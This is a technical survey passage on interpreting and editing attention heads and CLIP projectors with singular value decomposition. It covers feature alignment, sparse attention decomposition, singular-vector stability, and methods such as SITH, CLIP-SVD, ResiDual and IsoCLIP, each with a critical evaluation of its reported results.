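If the features aren't isotropic, the singular vector is a detector for a feature and can point in a different direction from the feature itself. Suppose there are two features, $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0.6,0.8)$. Using $x_1$ as its own detector gives 1 for $x_1$ but also 0.6 for $x_2$, which is a false alarm. The whitened version, $(1,-0.75)$, gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, but it is 37° away from $x_1$. Adding it to a token to insert the feature would therefore also add $(0,-0.75)$.

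The proof first shows that the loss is lowest only when the head's attention matches the target on every input. Two softmaxes match only if their scores differ by a constant, and subtracting one token's score from the others removes that constant. Since the tokens vary in every direction, the head's matrix must then equal the target matrix.

However, the theorem's target matrix already contains the whitened features. With more features than dimensions, generally no matrix can score the chosen pair 1 and all others 0, so the proof uses the least-squares approximation. The theorem therefore shows that training recovers this approximation and no other matrix. The evidence for training directly on the feature pairs comes from the simulations.

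### Several feature pairs

A head's singular vectors can match all the feature pairs it responds to only if the features are nearly perpendicular. Franco and colleagues tested this with 100 features in 50 dimensions and a head trained on 20 pairs. The target scores fell from 26 for the first pair to 7 for the last. All 40 features lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values were in the same order as the target scores.

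This happened because the features moved as well as the weights. In a smaller run with four pairs, the query direction for the strongest pair settled around step 1,500. The query direction for the second pair settled around step 4,000, and the second feature then shifted abruptly towards being perpendicular to the first. Another theorem in the paper supports this explanation. It shows that if overlap between features is penalized and the head can perform equally well with perpendicular features, then the features are perpendicular at the training optimum.

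Singular vectors are less likely to match single features in a real model, because many heads and feed-forward networks use the same features and may need them arranged differently. Franco and colleagues leave the case of several heads open, but they studied a head with too few dimensions for its task, giving it five dimensions and up to ten feature pairs. The strongest pairs mostly kept a singular vector each, while the weakest all shared the one with the smallest singular value. A singular vector with a small singular value may therefore stand for several unrelated features, which the head can confuse.

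### Uneven features

Real features are far from isotropic. Franco and colleagues estimated how far in GPT-2, using 24,576 directions per layer from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break hidden states into many rarely active directions. The most crowded direction in the space had $1+c$ times the average weight, with $c$ ranging from 10 to 55 across layers. Their theoretical guarantee of approximate alignment is informative only when $c$ is below about 0.11, so it doesn't apply to GPT-2.

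They tested larger values in the toy model. They froze 20 features, stretched them along a random direction with $c$ between 0 and 50, and trained only the head. The mean cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75.

A cosine of 0.75 is weaker evidence than it sounds. It corresponds to an angle of 41°, and each feature had ten singular vectors to match in a space of only ten dimensions. Ten random perpendicular axes would average about 0.61 by the same measure. In GPT-2, each head has 64 singular vectors in 768 dimensions, so chance would give only about 0.1, and 0.75 would be much stronger evidence.

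Multiplying the singular vectors by $\Sigma_X$, which undoes the whitening, improved the match considerably, as the first theorem predicts. Doing this in a real model requires an estimate of $\Sigma_X$, which in turn requires another source of candidate features.

### Sparse attention decomposition

One consequence of alignment can be tested without knowing any features. If a head attends to a token because of one or two features, and those features line up with singular vectors, one or two of the 64 terms in the score should be much larger than the rest. Researchers call this sparse attention decomposition.

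The test needs a quantity that ignores whatever all the tokens share, because the softmax cancels it. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, use relative attention, the score for one token minus the average score for the others:

$$\text{relative attention}(x,y_j)=\sum_i(x\cdot u_i)\,\sigma_i\,\big((y_j-\bar y)\cdot v_i\big)$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average of the other tokens' vectors. The total is positive whenever token $j$ gets more than an equal share of the attention.

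One way to measure how sparse the terms are is to count how many of the largest terms are needed to reach the total, but cancellation can make this count misleadingly low. For example, if the terms are 6, 5, −4 and −5, the total is 2 and the first term alone exceeds it, although all four terms are large. Another measure is the square of the terms' mean absolute value, divided by their mean square. It is 1 when all the terms are equal in size and $1/n$ when only one of $n$ terms is non-zero. In this example it is 0.98, which correctly shows that the terms aren't sparse.

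Franco and colleagues applied both measures to Pythia-160M, a small language model with many published training checkpoints. They used the indirect object identification task, where the model has to name the person who receives something. In their only prompt, Simon and Andrew are at work and Simon decides to give someone a basketball, so the right answer is "Andrew". They studied 12 heads that earlier work had linked to this task. Typically, 1 to 4 singular vectors were enough to rebuild a head's relative attention, and this number fell during training. In GPT-2, the number of vectors needed, averaged over 128 prompts, was also small for most heads.

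Two findings suggest that the sparsity doesn't come from a few dominant singular values, which could produce sparse terms without any alignment. The largest terms often corresponded to some of the smallest singular values, and the sparsity disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the two sets of singular vectors while keeping the singular values. But this rotation also changes the matrix and its scores. A stricter control would use the formula at the start of this section, which keeps every score and changes only how it is split into terms.

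These results are consistent with the alignment hypothesis but don't prove it. Some of the heads weren't very sparse, and all of them were chosen for their role in one task. Franco and colleagues also note that some singular vectors may align with a direction that many features share, in which case a large term wouldn't identify a specific feature.

The idea comes from *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024), which found that heads in GPT-2 usually needed 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. A head that attends to the previous token relied mainly on one term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used a broad range. Detecting a repeated token requires comparing everything about two tokens, so a head can use many terms and still have a clear function.

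They also tested causation by removing the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the directions a later head was using. This weakened the model's preference for the correct name in almost all the connections they tested, and adding more of the same part strengthened it. The edits were tiny, with a cosine similarity between the original and edited vectors that was generally above 0.999. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of the later head's other singular vectors, chosen at random. This control tests whether it matters which singular vectors are removed, but not whether singular vectors are better axes than any others, since both sets consist of singular vectors.

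A later version of the method, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, usually traced a connection to a single singular direction. A language model described each connection based on the text that activated it most, and a separate step checked whether the description fitted strongly activating text better than random text. Descriptions passed this check for 63% of connections in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The largest model had the lowest share, but size may not be the reason, since there were only three models and they came from different families.

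All of this evidence comes from language models. There seems to be no published test of sparse attention decomposition on a VLM, and the test would need changes. A text token that attends to a dog may spread its attention over dozens of patches, so the average of the other tokens would include dog patches, and subtracting it would remove part of the dog's signal. Comparing the dog's patches with the patches outside it would make more sense. Text tokens should also stay out of the average, because image and text vectors occupy different regions. Otherwise, a large term might mean only that the attended token is part of an image.

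### Several functions in one head

If singular vectors do match features, one head could have several functions, each with its own directions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for such directions in GPT-2. They decomposed the weights of every head and feed-forward network and gave each singular direction a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales it. They trained the masks to be as close to zero as possible while keeping the model's predictions similar. On the task with names, about 9% of the directions gave 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. Directions chosen by singular value or at random reproduced the predictions less well.

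One head in layer 9, which earlier work had described as copying names, had several directions with high masks. The seventh query–key pair gave positive scores to names (3.5 on average) and negative scores to action words such as "went" (−4.4). The 28th pair responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention, and the first pair responded to the opening token of the text. Ahmad and colleagues inferred these functions from the masks and activations, and didn't switch off each direction separately to see whether its function disappeared.

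The response to the first token is probably not specific to names. Ahmad and colleagues saw it in other heads and tasks, and Franco and Crovella (2025) describe "control signals" that make heads attend to one token by default. A direction can therefore be important to the model without representing any content.

Ahmad and colleagues did intervene on value–output directions, but in a different task. Their model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". They selected directions from several heads that promote gendered pronouns, and replaced each direction's activation with its average for the opposite gender. This switched 83.5% of the "he" answers to "she", but only 4.7% of the "she" answers to "he". When they also doubled the singular values, these figures rose to 100% and 67%.

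Multiplying the singular values by 20 reversed every answer in both directions. But the change was added directly to the model's final hidden state, where any large enough vector pointing towards "she" would produce "she". The lopsided result without amplification is more informative. Because the experiment changed sets of directions across several heads, it also doesn't show that the functions inside one head are independent.

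Their results include an example of a misleading label. One direction in layer 11 carried almost no information about the subject's gender, even though its top words were "herself", "Her" and "her" and its singular value of 22 was more than twice that of any other direction they list. Its average activation was 0.755 for male subjects and 0.774 for female subjects, and its mask was close to zero.

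Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, come closer to testing one direction within one head. In a head of Llama 3.2-1B, the second query–key pair links words such as "pumpkin" to seasonal events such as "Halloween", while the first pair seems to concern places of origin. Setting the second singular value to zero damaged the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". This is only one example, though they give others. They also used a language model to label the top three directions of every head. Many labels scored highly, but they did not treat those scores as evidence because such methods can produce plausible labels even for random directions.

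### Near-equal singular values

Even if a head uses perpendicular features, the SVD may fail to find them individually. In the toy experiments with several pairs, each pair had a different target score, so the singular values differed too. If two singular values had been equal, the SVD could not have separated the corresponding pairs. Near-equal values cause almost the same problem.

Take the matrices diag(1.00, 0.99) and diag(1.00, 0.50), whose singular vectors are the coordinate axes, and add 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of each. For a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix like these, the angle $\theta$ through which the vectors turn is given by

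$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2\times 0.01}{\text{gap between the singular values}}$$

| Singular values before | Singular values after | Angle turned | Largest angle the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.99 | 1.006, 0.984 | 31.7° | No limit |
| 1.00, 0.50 | 1.000, 0.500 | 1.1° | 2.3° |

The singular values hardly move in either case, so the spectrum gives no sign that the directions in the first matrix have changed completely.

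The bound in the last column comes from the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result from 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that needs only the gaps in the original matrix. For a symmetric matrix that changes by $E$, the angle turned by eigenvector $i$ satisfies

$$\sin\theta_i\le\frac{2\lVert E\rVert}{\text{gap to the nearest other eigenvalue}}$$

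where $\lVert E\rVert$ is the largest singular value of $E$, here 0.01. For the first matrix, the right-hand side is 2, which is no restriction because a sine never exceeds 1. Attention matrices are generally not symmetric, and for them Yu and colleagues give a version of Wedin's theorem, the counterpart for singular vectors:

$$\sin\theta_i\le\frac{2\,(2\sigma_1+\lVert E\rVert)\,\lVert E\rVert}{\min(\sigma_{i-1}^2-\sigma_i^2,\;\sigma_i^2-\sigma_{i+1}^2)}$$

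These bounds cover the worst case. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, derive a better bound for changes unrelated to the original matrix, such as random noise.

Singular vectors with nearly equal singular values can span a stable subspace even when the individual vectors are unstable. Extending the first example to diag(1.00, 0.99, 0.50) and adding 0.01 to every off-diagonal entry again turns the first two singular vectors by about 32°, but almost entirely within the plane they span, which tilts by only 1.6°. In a flat part of a spectrum, an analyst can therefore rely only on the meaning of the subspace, and labeling each direction separately would be a mistake.

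When singular values lie close together, as in the flat band in the middle of the spectrum of CLIP's projectors, the individual singular vectors could be arbitrary mixtures. Sparse attention decomposition could have the same problem, because its large terms often come from the smallest singular values, which may lie close together. A head may depend on these terms even if their individual directions are arbitrary mixtures.

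### A checklist of controls

1. Rotate the basis. Replace the singular vectors with random rotations of them inside the head's own subspace, then repeat the whole analysis, including any labelling. If the rotated directions give equally sparse terms or equally convincing labels, the result doesn't depend on the singular vectors.

2. Ablate random directions. Compare the effect of removing the chosen direction with the effect of removing random ones, both from the same head and from the whole space. The edits should change the hidden state by the same amount, because a larger edit will usually have a larger effect.

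3. Check stability across seeds or checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints of one training run can be compared vector by vector. Models trained from different random seeds have unrelated coordinates, so compare how strongly their directions respond to the same inputs instead. Where singular values are close together, compare subspaces.

4. Run a causal test on held-out inputs. Choose and label the direction on one set of inputs, write down what removing or strengthening it should do, and test that on another set. Include inputs on which the edit should have no effect, and report the result without amplification.

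## Editing a model by rescaling its singular directions

In the causal test at the end of the previous section's checklist, a researcher removes or strengthens a direction and checks whether the model changes as the label predicts. Researchers can also remove or strengthen directions to correct a model's errors or adapt it to a new task.

### Changing the singular values

To edit a matrix, keep its singular vectors, multiply each singular value by a factor $\alpha_i$, and add the pairs up again:

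$$W'=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\sigma_i\,u_i^\top v_i$$

A factor of 0 removes a pair, a factor between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a factor above 1 strengthens it. A negative factor flips the sign of the pair's output. In the 2 × 2 example from the first section, removing the second pair leaves a matrix with both rows equal to (1.5, 4.5), while doubling that pair's singular value gives the rows (4.5, 3.5) and (−1.5, 5.5).

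An attention head stores $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately, so an edited product has to be split back into two matrices. One way is to use the vectors $\alpha_i\sigma_iu_i$ as the columns of the new $W_V$ and the vectors $v_i$ as the rows of the new $W_O$. Both matrices keep their original shapes, so the edited model takes no more compute to run.

SITH labels CLIP's write directions from the weights, but it describes only one sign of each direction. Setting $\alpha_i$ to zero removes both signs, so an edit can delete something the label doesn't cover.

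Methods differ in how they choose the factors. Gentile and colleagues choose them from SITH's labels, either by having a language model rate the labels or by comparing the labels with the class names. CLIP-SVD and ResiDual, covered below, learn the factors from labelled images.

### Removing backgrounds

The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitats, such as a seabird in a forest. A model that relies on the background will misclassify these birds. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where it does worst.

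For each of the 4,096 write directions in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, Gentile and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the five concepts that SITH had assigned to it. They asked GPT-5-mini to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly the concepts related to backgrounds or locations. They then set the singular value of every direction rated 3 or higher to zero.

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
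|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Remove as many directions at random | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Remove whole heads chosen with TextSpan | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Remove directions chosen with SITH | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Choosing directions by label works, since removing random directions makes the model slightly worse. The random edit matches the number of directions but not their singular values, so it may not be equally large. But removing whole heads achieves 20.1 of the 22.7 points gained in the worst group, or 89%, so most of the benefit comes from knowing which heads process backgrounds rather than from separating the directions inside them.

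The method also requires a person to know in advance that the background is misleading, because nothing in the weights indicates this. The same edit would presumably harm a model meant to recognise scenes.

### Removing unsafe content

The second test used ViSU, a dataset of matched safe and unsafe images and captions. The model receives an image or caption as a query and searches a pool of safe and unsafe items. It should retrieve the corresponding safe item even when the query is unsafe. The score is the percentage of queries for which that item is among the top ten results.

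GPT-5-mini again rated the labels, this time against seven categories including violence, sexual content and self-harm. Gentile and colleagues set the singular values of directions rated 4 or 5 to 0 and those of directions rated 3 to −1, according to their supplement.

The second rule is strange because it reverses the doubtful cases but only removes the clear ones. It also gives every reversed direction the same gain, so a direction with an original singular value of 0.2 would write five times as strongly, with the opposite sign.

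| Model | Safe text → images | Safe image → texts | Unsafe text → images | Unsafe image → texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 75.1 | 77.0 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| OpenCLIP edited with SITH | 74.5 | 77.3 | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 69.2 | 73.9 | 46.3 | 62.3 |

The edit barely helps with unsafe queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained specifically for this purpose, does far better. Safe-CLIP started from OpenAI's CLIP rather than OpenCLIP, so the method doesn't account for the whole difference, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Gentile and colleagues point out that their edited model beats Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but the unedited OpenCLIP does too, so that advantage doesn't come from the edit.

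One likely reason for the weak result is that SITH edits only the image encoder, so an unsafe caption still gets the same vector as before. The gain is indeed larger for image queries (1.5 points) than for text queries (0.2 points), though both are small. Unsafe content may also depend on feed-forward networks and earlier layers, which the edit does not change.

### Rescaling by similarity to class names

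For ordinary classification, there is no single unwanted concept to remove. Gentile and colleagues instead strengthen the directions related to the classes and weaken the rest. They first use COMP, SITH's concept-selection algorithm, to break each class name's text embedding into concepts, excluding the class names themselves. The resulting concepts form a task pool. A write direction with concepts $t_k$ and coefficients $c_k$ then gets a relevance score and a factor:

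$$R=\sum_k c_k\,\max_{s\,\in\,\text{task pool}}\cos(t_k,s),\qquad \alpha=\max(0.8,\;R+\tau)$$

The constant $\tau$ shifts the scores so that only the most relevant directions get a factor above 1. No direction loses more than 20% of its gain.

The score depends on both relevance and how well the label fits. A cosine similarity is at most 1, so $R$ can't exceed the sum of the coefficients. In the earlier section on labels, that sum was 0.91 for the "red" direction and 0.38 for "the letter M". If $\tau$ were 0.5, the letter direction's factor couldn't exceed 0.88, even if the task were reading letters.

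| Dataset | Unedited | Random factors | SITH factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Aircraft | 36.6 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| Textures | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

Rescaling the singular directions raises accuracy in every case, by 0.3 to 1.0 points, while random scaling factors always lower it slightly. But the gains are small, since 0.3 points on the aircraft test set is only about ten of its 3,333 images. The edit's advantage is that it needs no labelled images, though using a few labelled images improves accuracy much more.

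### CLIP-SVD: learning the singular values

Koleilat, Rivaz and Xiao (2025) introduced CLIP-SVD in *Singular Value Few-shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*. The method decomposes the attention and feed-forward matrices in every layer of both encoders, freezes the singular vectors and trains only the singular values, which make up about 0.04% of the model's parameters. The journal version, *CLIP-SVD* (2026), describes the method as an application of singular value fine-tuning, which other researchers developed in 2022 for image segmentation.

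The tests covered 11 datasets of natural images and 10 of medical images, with 1 to 16 training examples per class. The table shows average accuracy over three runs. CLIP-LoRA freezes the original weights and trains low-rank matrices that it adds to them. BiomedCoOp trains text prompts, represented as vectors, for BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images.

| Images and method | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
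|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, untrained CLIP | 65.36 | | | | | |
| Natural, CLIP-LoRA | | 72.20 | 75.41 | 77.32 | 80.10 | 82.89 |
| Natural, CLIP-SVD | | 73.20 | 76.06 | 78.18 | 80.55 | 82.97 |
| Medical, untrained BiomedCLIP | 42.38 | | | | | |
| Medical, BiomedCoOp | | 56.87 | 59.32 | 64.34 | 68.96 | 73.41 |
| Medical, CLIP-SVD | | 56.35 | 62.63 | 68.02 | 73.26 | 76.46 |

On natural images, CLIP-SVD's lead over CLIP-LoRA shrinks from 1.00 point with one example to 0.08 with sixteen. One would expect this if restricting training to singular values mainly prevents overfitting, which matters less as data increases. On medical images, CLIP-SVD is slightly behind with one example and ahead by 3 to 4 points with more. Part of this lead may come from tuning, since Koleilat and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each medical dataset.

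The trained model also keeps its ability to recognise other things. When Koleilat and colleagues trained on some classes of each natural-image dataset and tested on the rest, accuracy on the unseen classes was 76.29%, compared with 74.22% for untrained CLIP and 74.80% for CLIP-LoRA. CoOp, an older method that trains only the prompt, fell to 63.22%. After training on ImageNet, CLIP-SVD averaged 66.47% on the ten other natural-image datasets, compared with 65.15% for untrained CLIP. (The average of 66.99% that Koleilat and colleagues report for CLIP-SVD also includes ImageNet itself.)

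Most of the improvement comes from rescaling the attention output matrices $W_O$, which write to the residual stream, and the feed-forward matrices, which process it after attention. With four examples per natural-image class, rescaling only $W_O$ raised accuracy from 65.36% to 75.45%. Including the feed-forward matrices raised it to 77.78%, and adding the query, key and value matrices gave only another 0.40 points. Rescaling one encoder alone gave 75.78% for text and 74.31% for images, compared with 78.18% for both. SITH's edits don't change the text encoder or the feed-forward networks, which may partly explain why they improve classification so little.

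CLIP-SVD differs from SITH's edits in more than its training, because it decomposes $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately. Rescaling the singular values of either matrix generally turns the singular vectors of their product. For example, if $W_V=\text{diag}(2,1)$ and $W_O$ is the 2 × 2 matrix from the first section, doubling the first singular value of $W_V$ turns the product's first write direction by almost 5°. The head can still write to the same subspace as long as no singular value reaches zero, but the individual write directions within it change.

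Koleilat and colleagues also ranked heads by how much their singular values had changed, and labelled the top ones with TextSpan. For satellite images, the first label of the most changed head was "Aerial view of an agricultural field". For textures, it was "Collage of textures". Other heads fit their tasks less well. The second most changed head for satellite images was about mood and atmosphere, and the second for scene recognition was about numbers and symbols. The ranking adds up absolute changes, so a head can also rank highly because training weakened it.

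One argument for training so few parameters is that full fine-tuning may damage what a model learned in pretraining. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) instead attributes failures in few-shot CLIP training to the Adam optimiser and argues that plain stochastic gradient descent succeeds. Koleilat and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam. If the optimiser is the problem, CLIP-SVD's main advantage may be how few parameters it trains, rather than its accuracy.

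### ResiDual: rescaling what heads actually write

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), who later developed Head Pursuit, rescale principal components of activations in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*. They run 80,000 ImageNet images through CLIP's image encoder and record what each head and feed-forward network contributes to the final image vector. PCA then gives each of these units a mean $\mu$ and a set of principal components $p_i$. With a learned factor $\lambda_i$ for each component, a contribution $x$ becomes

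$$x'=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\big((x-\mu)\cdot p_i\big)\,p_i$$

The new image vector is the sum of the rescaled contributions. In the shared space, a head's principal components lie in the same subspace as its write directions, but the components are usually different axes because they also depend on the images and the attention weights. ResiDual leaves the weights unchanged, so later layers still receive the original outputs.

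The table gives the average accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 over ten datasets and its accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Training used each dataset's training split, so these results aren't comparable with CLIP-SVD's few-shot ones.

| What is trained | Trained numbers | Average | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70 | 41 |
| One factor per head | 384 | 84 | 70 |
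| One factor per component of the final vector | 768 | 84 | 64 |
| ResiDual, heads only, main components | 13,200 | 91 | 85 |
| ResiDual, all units and components | 43,000 | 92 | 86 |
| Any linear map of the final vector | 590,000 | 91 | 75 |

Here, separating directions within heads does help. Weighting whole heads gains 14 points, while weighting their main components gains 21. The comparison isn't entirely fair because weighting components uses over 30 times as many trained parameters, but the extra 7 points are a larger share of the total gain than SITH's finer decomposition added on Waterbirds.

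On the house numbers, a linear map of the final vector does 11 points worse than ResiDual, even though it can rotate and stretch the vector in any way and has more than ten times as many trained parameters. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) attributes this to information that is present in specialised heads but "washes out" when the model adds all the units together. That is plausible, because no map of the sum can recover contributions that have cancelled, whereas ResiDual can rescale each contribution before the addition.

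The advantage depends on the model. On the smaller OpenAI ViT-B model, the linear map averaged 86% and ResiDual 85%, and on photographs of cars the linear map scored 83% and ResiDual 75%. Basile and colleagues note that ResiDual can work only if the units already contain components relevant to the task. Computing the components from each dataset instead of ImageNet left the average for the larger OpenCLIP model at 92%, so the ImageNet components seem general enough for these tasks.

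### What fine-tuning does to the spectrum

CLIP-SVD can't change the singular vectors of the matrices it trains. Gentile and colleagues checked whether ordinary fine-tuning, which is free to change them, does so in practice. They trained the value and output matrices in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 on flowers, pets and birds, once directly and once with LoRA, the low-rank method behind CLIP-LoRA. They then compared each head's write directions before and after training.

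Their measure is adapted from ResiDual. It repeatedly pairs the most similar old and new directions that are still unmatched. If the $n$-th match is between old direction $i(n)$ and new direction $j(n)$, with absolute cosine similarity $c_n$, then

$$\text{similarity}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_n\big(c_n\,\sigma_{i(n)}\,\sigma'_{j(n)}\big)^2}{\sum_n(\sigma_n\,\sigma'_n)^2}}$$

Here $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the old and new singular values. The similarity stayed high for all three datasets and both kinds of training. Gentile and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly reweights a stable set of features rather than adding entirely new ones.

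The measure can't support the first half of that conclusion. If the directions stay the same and the singular values keep their order, the similarity is exactly 1, no matter how much the singular values change. A high score is therefore equally consistent with heavy reweighting and almost no change. Testing for reweighting requires comparing the singular values themselves.

A high similarity is also weak evidence against new features, because directions with large singular values dominate the sums. Suppose a head has singular values of 10, 5 and 0.1, and training replaces the third write direction with a perpendicular one whose singular value is 0.5. The new direction has five times the gain of the old one, but the similarity falls by only about one part in ten million.

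Gentile and colleagues then took the SVD of the weight change, $\Delta W=W_{VO}^{\text{after}}-W_{VO}^{\text{before}}$. They labelled the write directions with COMP and used GPT-5-mini to check whether each label was relevant to the training data. Most were, including "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower" for flowers, "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau" for pets, and "black catbird" and "chiffchaff" for birds.

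These labels are partly expected, because CLIP-style training compares an image's vector with the embeddings of the class names. In the last layer, the gradient for the class token is therefore roughly a combination of those embeddings, backpropagated through the image projector. Training on flowers pushes the output matrices to write along directions made from flower-name embeddings, and COMP then describes those directions using text embeddings. The labels show that training changed the weights as intended, but not how the model now recognises a flower.

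### Reweighting old features or learning new ones

The two possibilities make different predictions about $\Delta W$. Using the head's original read and write directions, define

$$m_{ij}=u_i\,\Delta W\,v_j^\top$$

The entry $m_{ii}$ is the change in the gain of pair $i$. For $i\ne j$, $m_{ij}$ is a new connection from a direction the head already read to one it already wrote. Any part of $\Delta W$ that these entries don't capture involves a direction the head couldn't read or write before.

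If the change were pure reweighting, every $m_{ij}$ with $i\ne j$ would be zero and there would be no remainder. The singular vectors of $\Delta W$ would then be the head's original ones, apart from ties between singular values, and would have the same labels. Training only the singular values of $W_{VO}$ would allow only this kind of change. The fine-tuning method *SVFT* also trains a chosen number of the connections with $i\ne j$, to get closer to the performance of full fine-tuning.

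Labels such as "egyptian mau" and "chiffchaff" are evidence against pure reweighting, unless the same heads already had directions with those labels. It would be easy to check this by using SITH to label the original directions too. A direction that is new to a head can also already exist elsewhere in the model. Before fine-tuning, OpenCLIP classified 76.5% of the flower images correctly, so it must already have represented most of the differences between those flowers. Fine-tuning may have made more heads write along these existing directions.

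CLIP-SVD provides the best evidence that new directions are often unnecessary, since it matched or beat CLIP-LoRA, which can add them, at every number of examples tested. But this result shows what is sufficient with up to 16 examples per class, not what unrestricted fine-tuning does. ResiDual's deficit on cars suggests that reweighting can fall short when there is more data and the classes differ in small details. CLIP-SVD's changes also pass through nonlinear attention and feed-forward layers, so rescaling existing directions in one layer could produce new features in a later one.

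For a single head, the weights before and after training are enough to answer the question. They determine what share of $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2$ comes from changed gains, what share from new connections, and what share from directions outside the original ones. The similarity score and the labels don't separate these shares.

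## Decomposing CLIP's projectors: how image and text are linked

SITH and CLIP-SVD change matrices inside CLIP's encoders. Magistri and colleagues edit only the two projectors and use the product of the two to decide what to remove. They aim to make CLIP better at comparing images with each other.

People often use CLIP's image encoder to compare images with each other, for example to find photographs similar to a given one. But CLIP's training only compares images with captions, so it doesn't directly require two photographs of the same breed of dog to be close together. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati et al., 2025) calls this weakness intra-modal misalignment and finds that CLIP retrieves similar images more accurately if the query image is first converted into text, so that CLIP compares text with images, as in training.

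### The inter-modal operator

With $\Psi=W_iW_t^\top$ for the inter-modal operator, CLIP's similarity score for an image vector $f$ and a caption vector $g$ becomes

$$\text{sim}(f,g)=\frac{f\,\Psi\,g^\top}{\lVert fW_i\rVert\,\lVert gW_t\rVert}$$

In ViT-B/16, $f$ has 768 numbers and $g$ has 512, so $\Psi$ is a 768 × 512 matrix with up to 512 singular values. Its SVD pairs each image direction $u_j$ with a text direction $v_j$, and the numerator becomes a sum of terms $(f\cdot u_j)\,\sigma_j\,(v_j\cdot g)$.

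Comparing two images uses a different matrix, the intra-modal operator $\Psi_i=W_iW_i^\top$:

$$\text{sim}(f,f')=\frac{f\,\Psi_i\,f'^\top}{\lVert fW_i\rVert\,\lVert f'W_i\rVert}$$

Rotating the shared space leaves both products unchanged, so a single coordinate of a CLIP embedding has no fixed meaning. Zhao and Li (2026) prove in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* that rotations are the only changes of basis that preserve every cosine similarity.

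### What training does to an image vector

Magistri and colleagues use the gradient of CLIP's loss to argue that training shapes $\Psi$ for comparing images with text but doesn't shape $\Psi_i$ for comparing images with each other. In the half of the loss for matching an image to its caption, let $s$ be the similarity between image $f$ and its true caption $g$, $p$ the softmax probability of that caption, and $\tau$ the temperature, which divides all the similarities before the softmax. The derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is $(p-1)/\tau$. This is negative, so training raises $s$, by less as $p$ approaches 1.

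To see how $f$ has to move to raise $s$, write $s=\alpha\,f\Psi g^\top$, where $\alpha$ is one over the product of the two lengths. The length of $fW_i$ also depends on $f$, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial f}=\alpha\,g\Psi^\top-s\,\frac{f\,\Psi_i}{\lVert fW_i\rVert^2}$$

The text term, $g\Psi^\top=gW_tW_i^\top$, is the caption's vector mapped into the shared space and then back into the image encoder's space. Training pulls the image vector in that direction. The term with $\Psi_i$ comes from the normalisation, and the only image vector in it is $f$. In the dot product of the gradient with $f$, the text term gives $s$ and the normalisation term gives $-s$. They cancel, so the gradient has no component along $f$, as expected, because lengthening $f$ doesn't change a cosine similarity.

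Wrong captions add terms of the same form with the opposite sign, so they also push the image away through $\Psi$. In the other half of the loss, which matches each caption to an image, the other images in the batch affect the gradient only through the softmax probability. They change how strongly a caption pulls or pushes $f$, but no term pulls one image towards another.

This argument is correct but narrower than it may sound. $W_i$ is trained, so $\Psi_i$ also changes throughout training. Two images that training pulls towards similar captions will also usually end up close together, even though neither attracts the other directly.

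### The spectrum and its three bands

Magistri and colleagues plotted the singular values of $\Psi$ for ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, each in OpenAI's original version and in an OpenCLIP version trained on DataComp, a public collection of image–text pairs. In all four models, the values fall steeply over roughly the first 50 directions, stay nearly flat across a wide middle band, and fall steeply again over roughly the last 50. In the middle band, which they call approximately isotropic, $\Psi$ stretches all directions by about the same amount, so a vector passes between the image and text spaces with little distortion.

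One experiment tested what each part of the spectrum contributes by restricting the projectors of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 to the top 50 directions, the bottom 50, or 50 around the midpoint. Each version was then tested on image-to-image and text-to-text retrieval. The middle directions did far better on both tasks. The top directions made nearly all pairs look very similar, whether or not they matched. The bottom directions gave lower similarities but also failed to separate matching pairs from non-matching ones.

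Both ends of the spectrum failed, but the top directions were worse for images and the bottom directions were worse for text. Magistri and colleagues infer from this that the top of the spectrum is mostly specific to text, the bottom is mostly specific to images, and the middle is shared.

A follow-up test started with the 50 middle directions and gradually added as many as 50 from either end. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, both additions lowered the score, and the top directions lowered it more. But every version scored below 30, compared with 31.6 for the unedited projector. Fifty middle directions are too few, so the practical method has to keep many more.

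### Removing both ends

The method, IsoCLIP, requires no training:

1. Compute $\Psi=W_iW_t^\top$ and its SVD.
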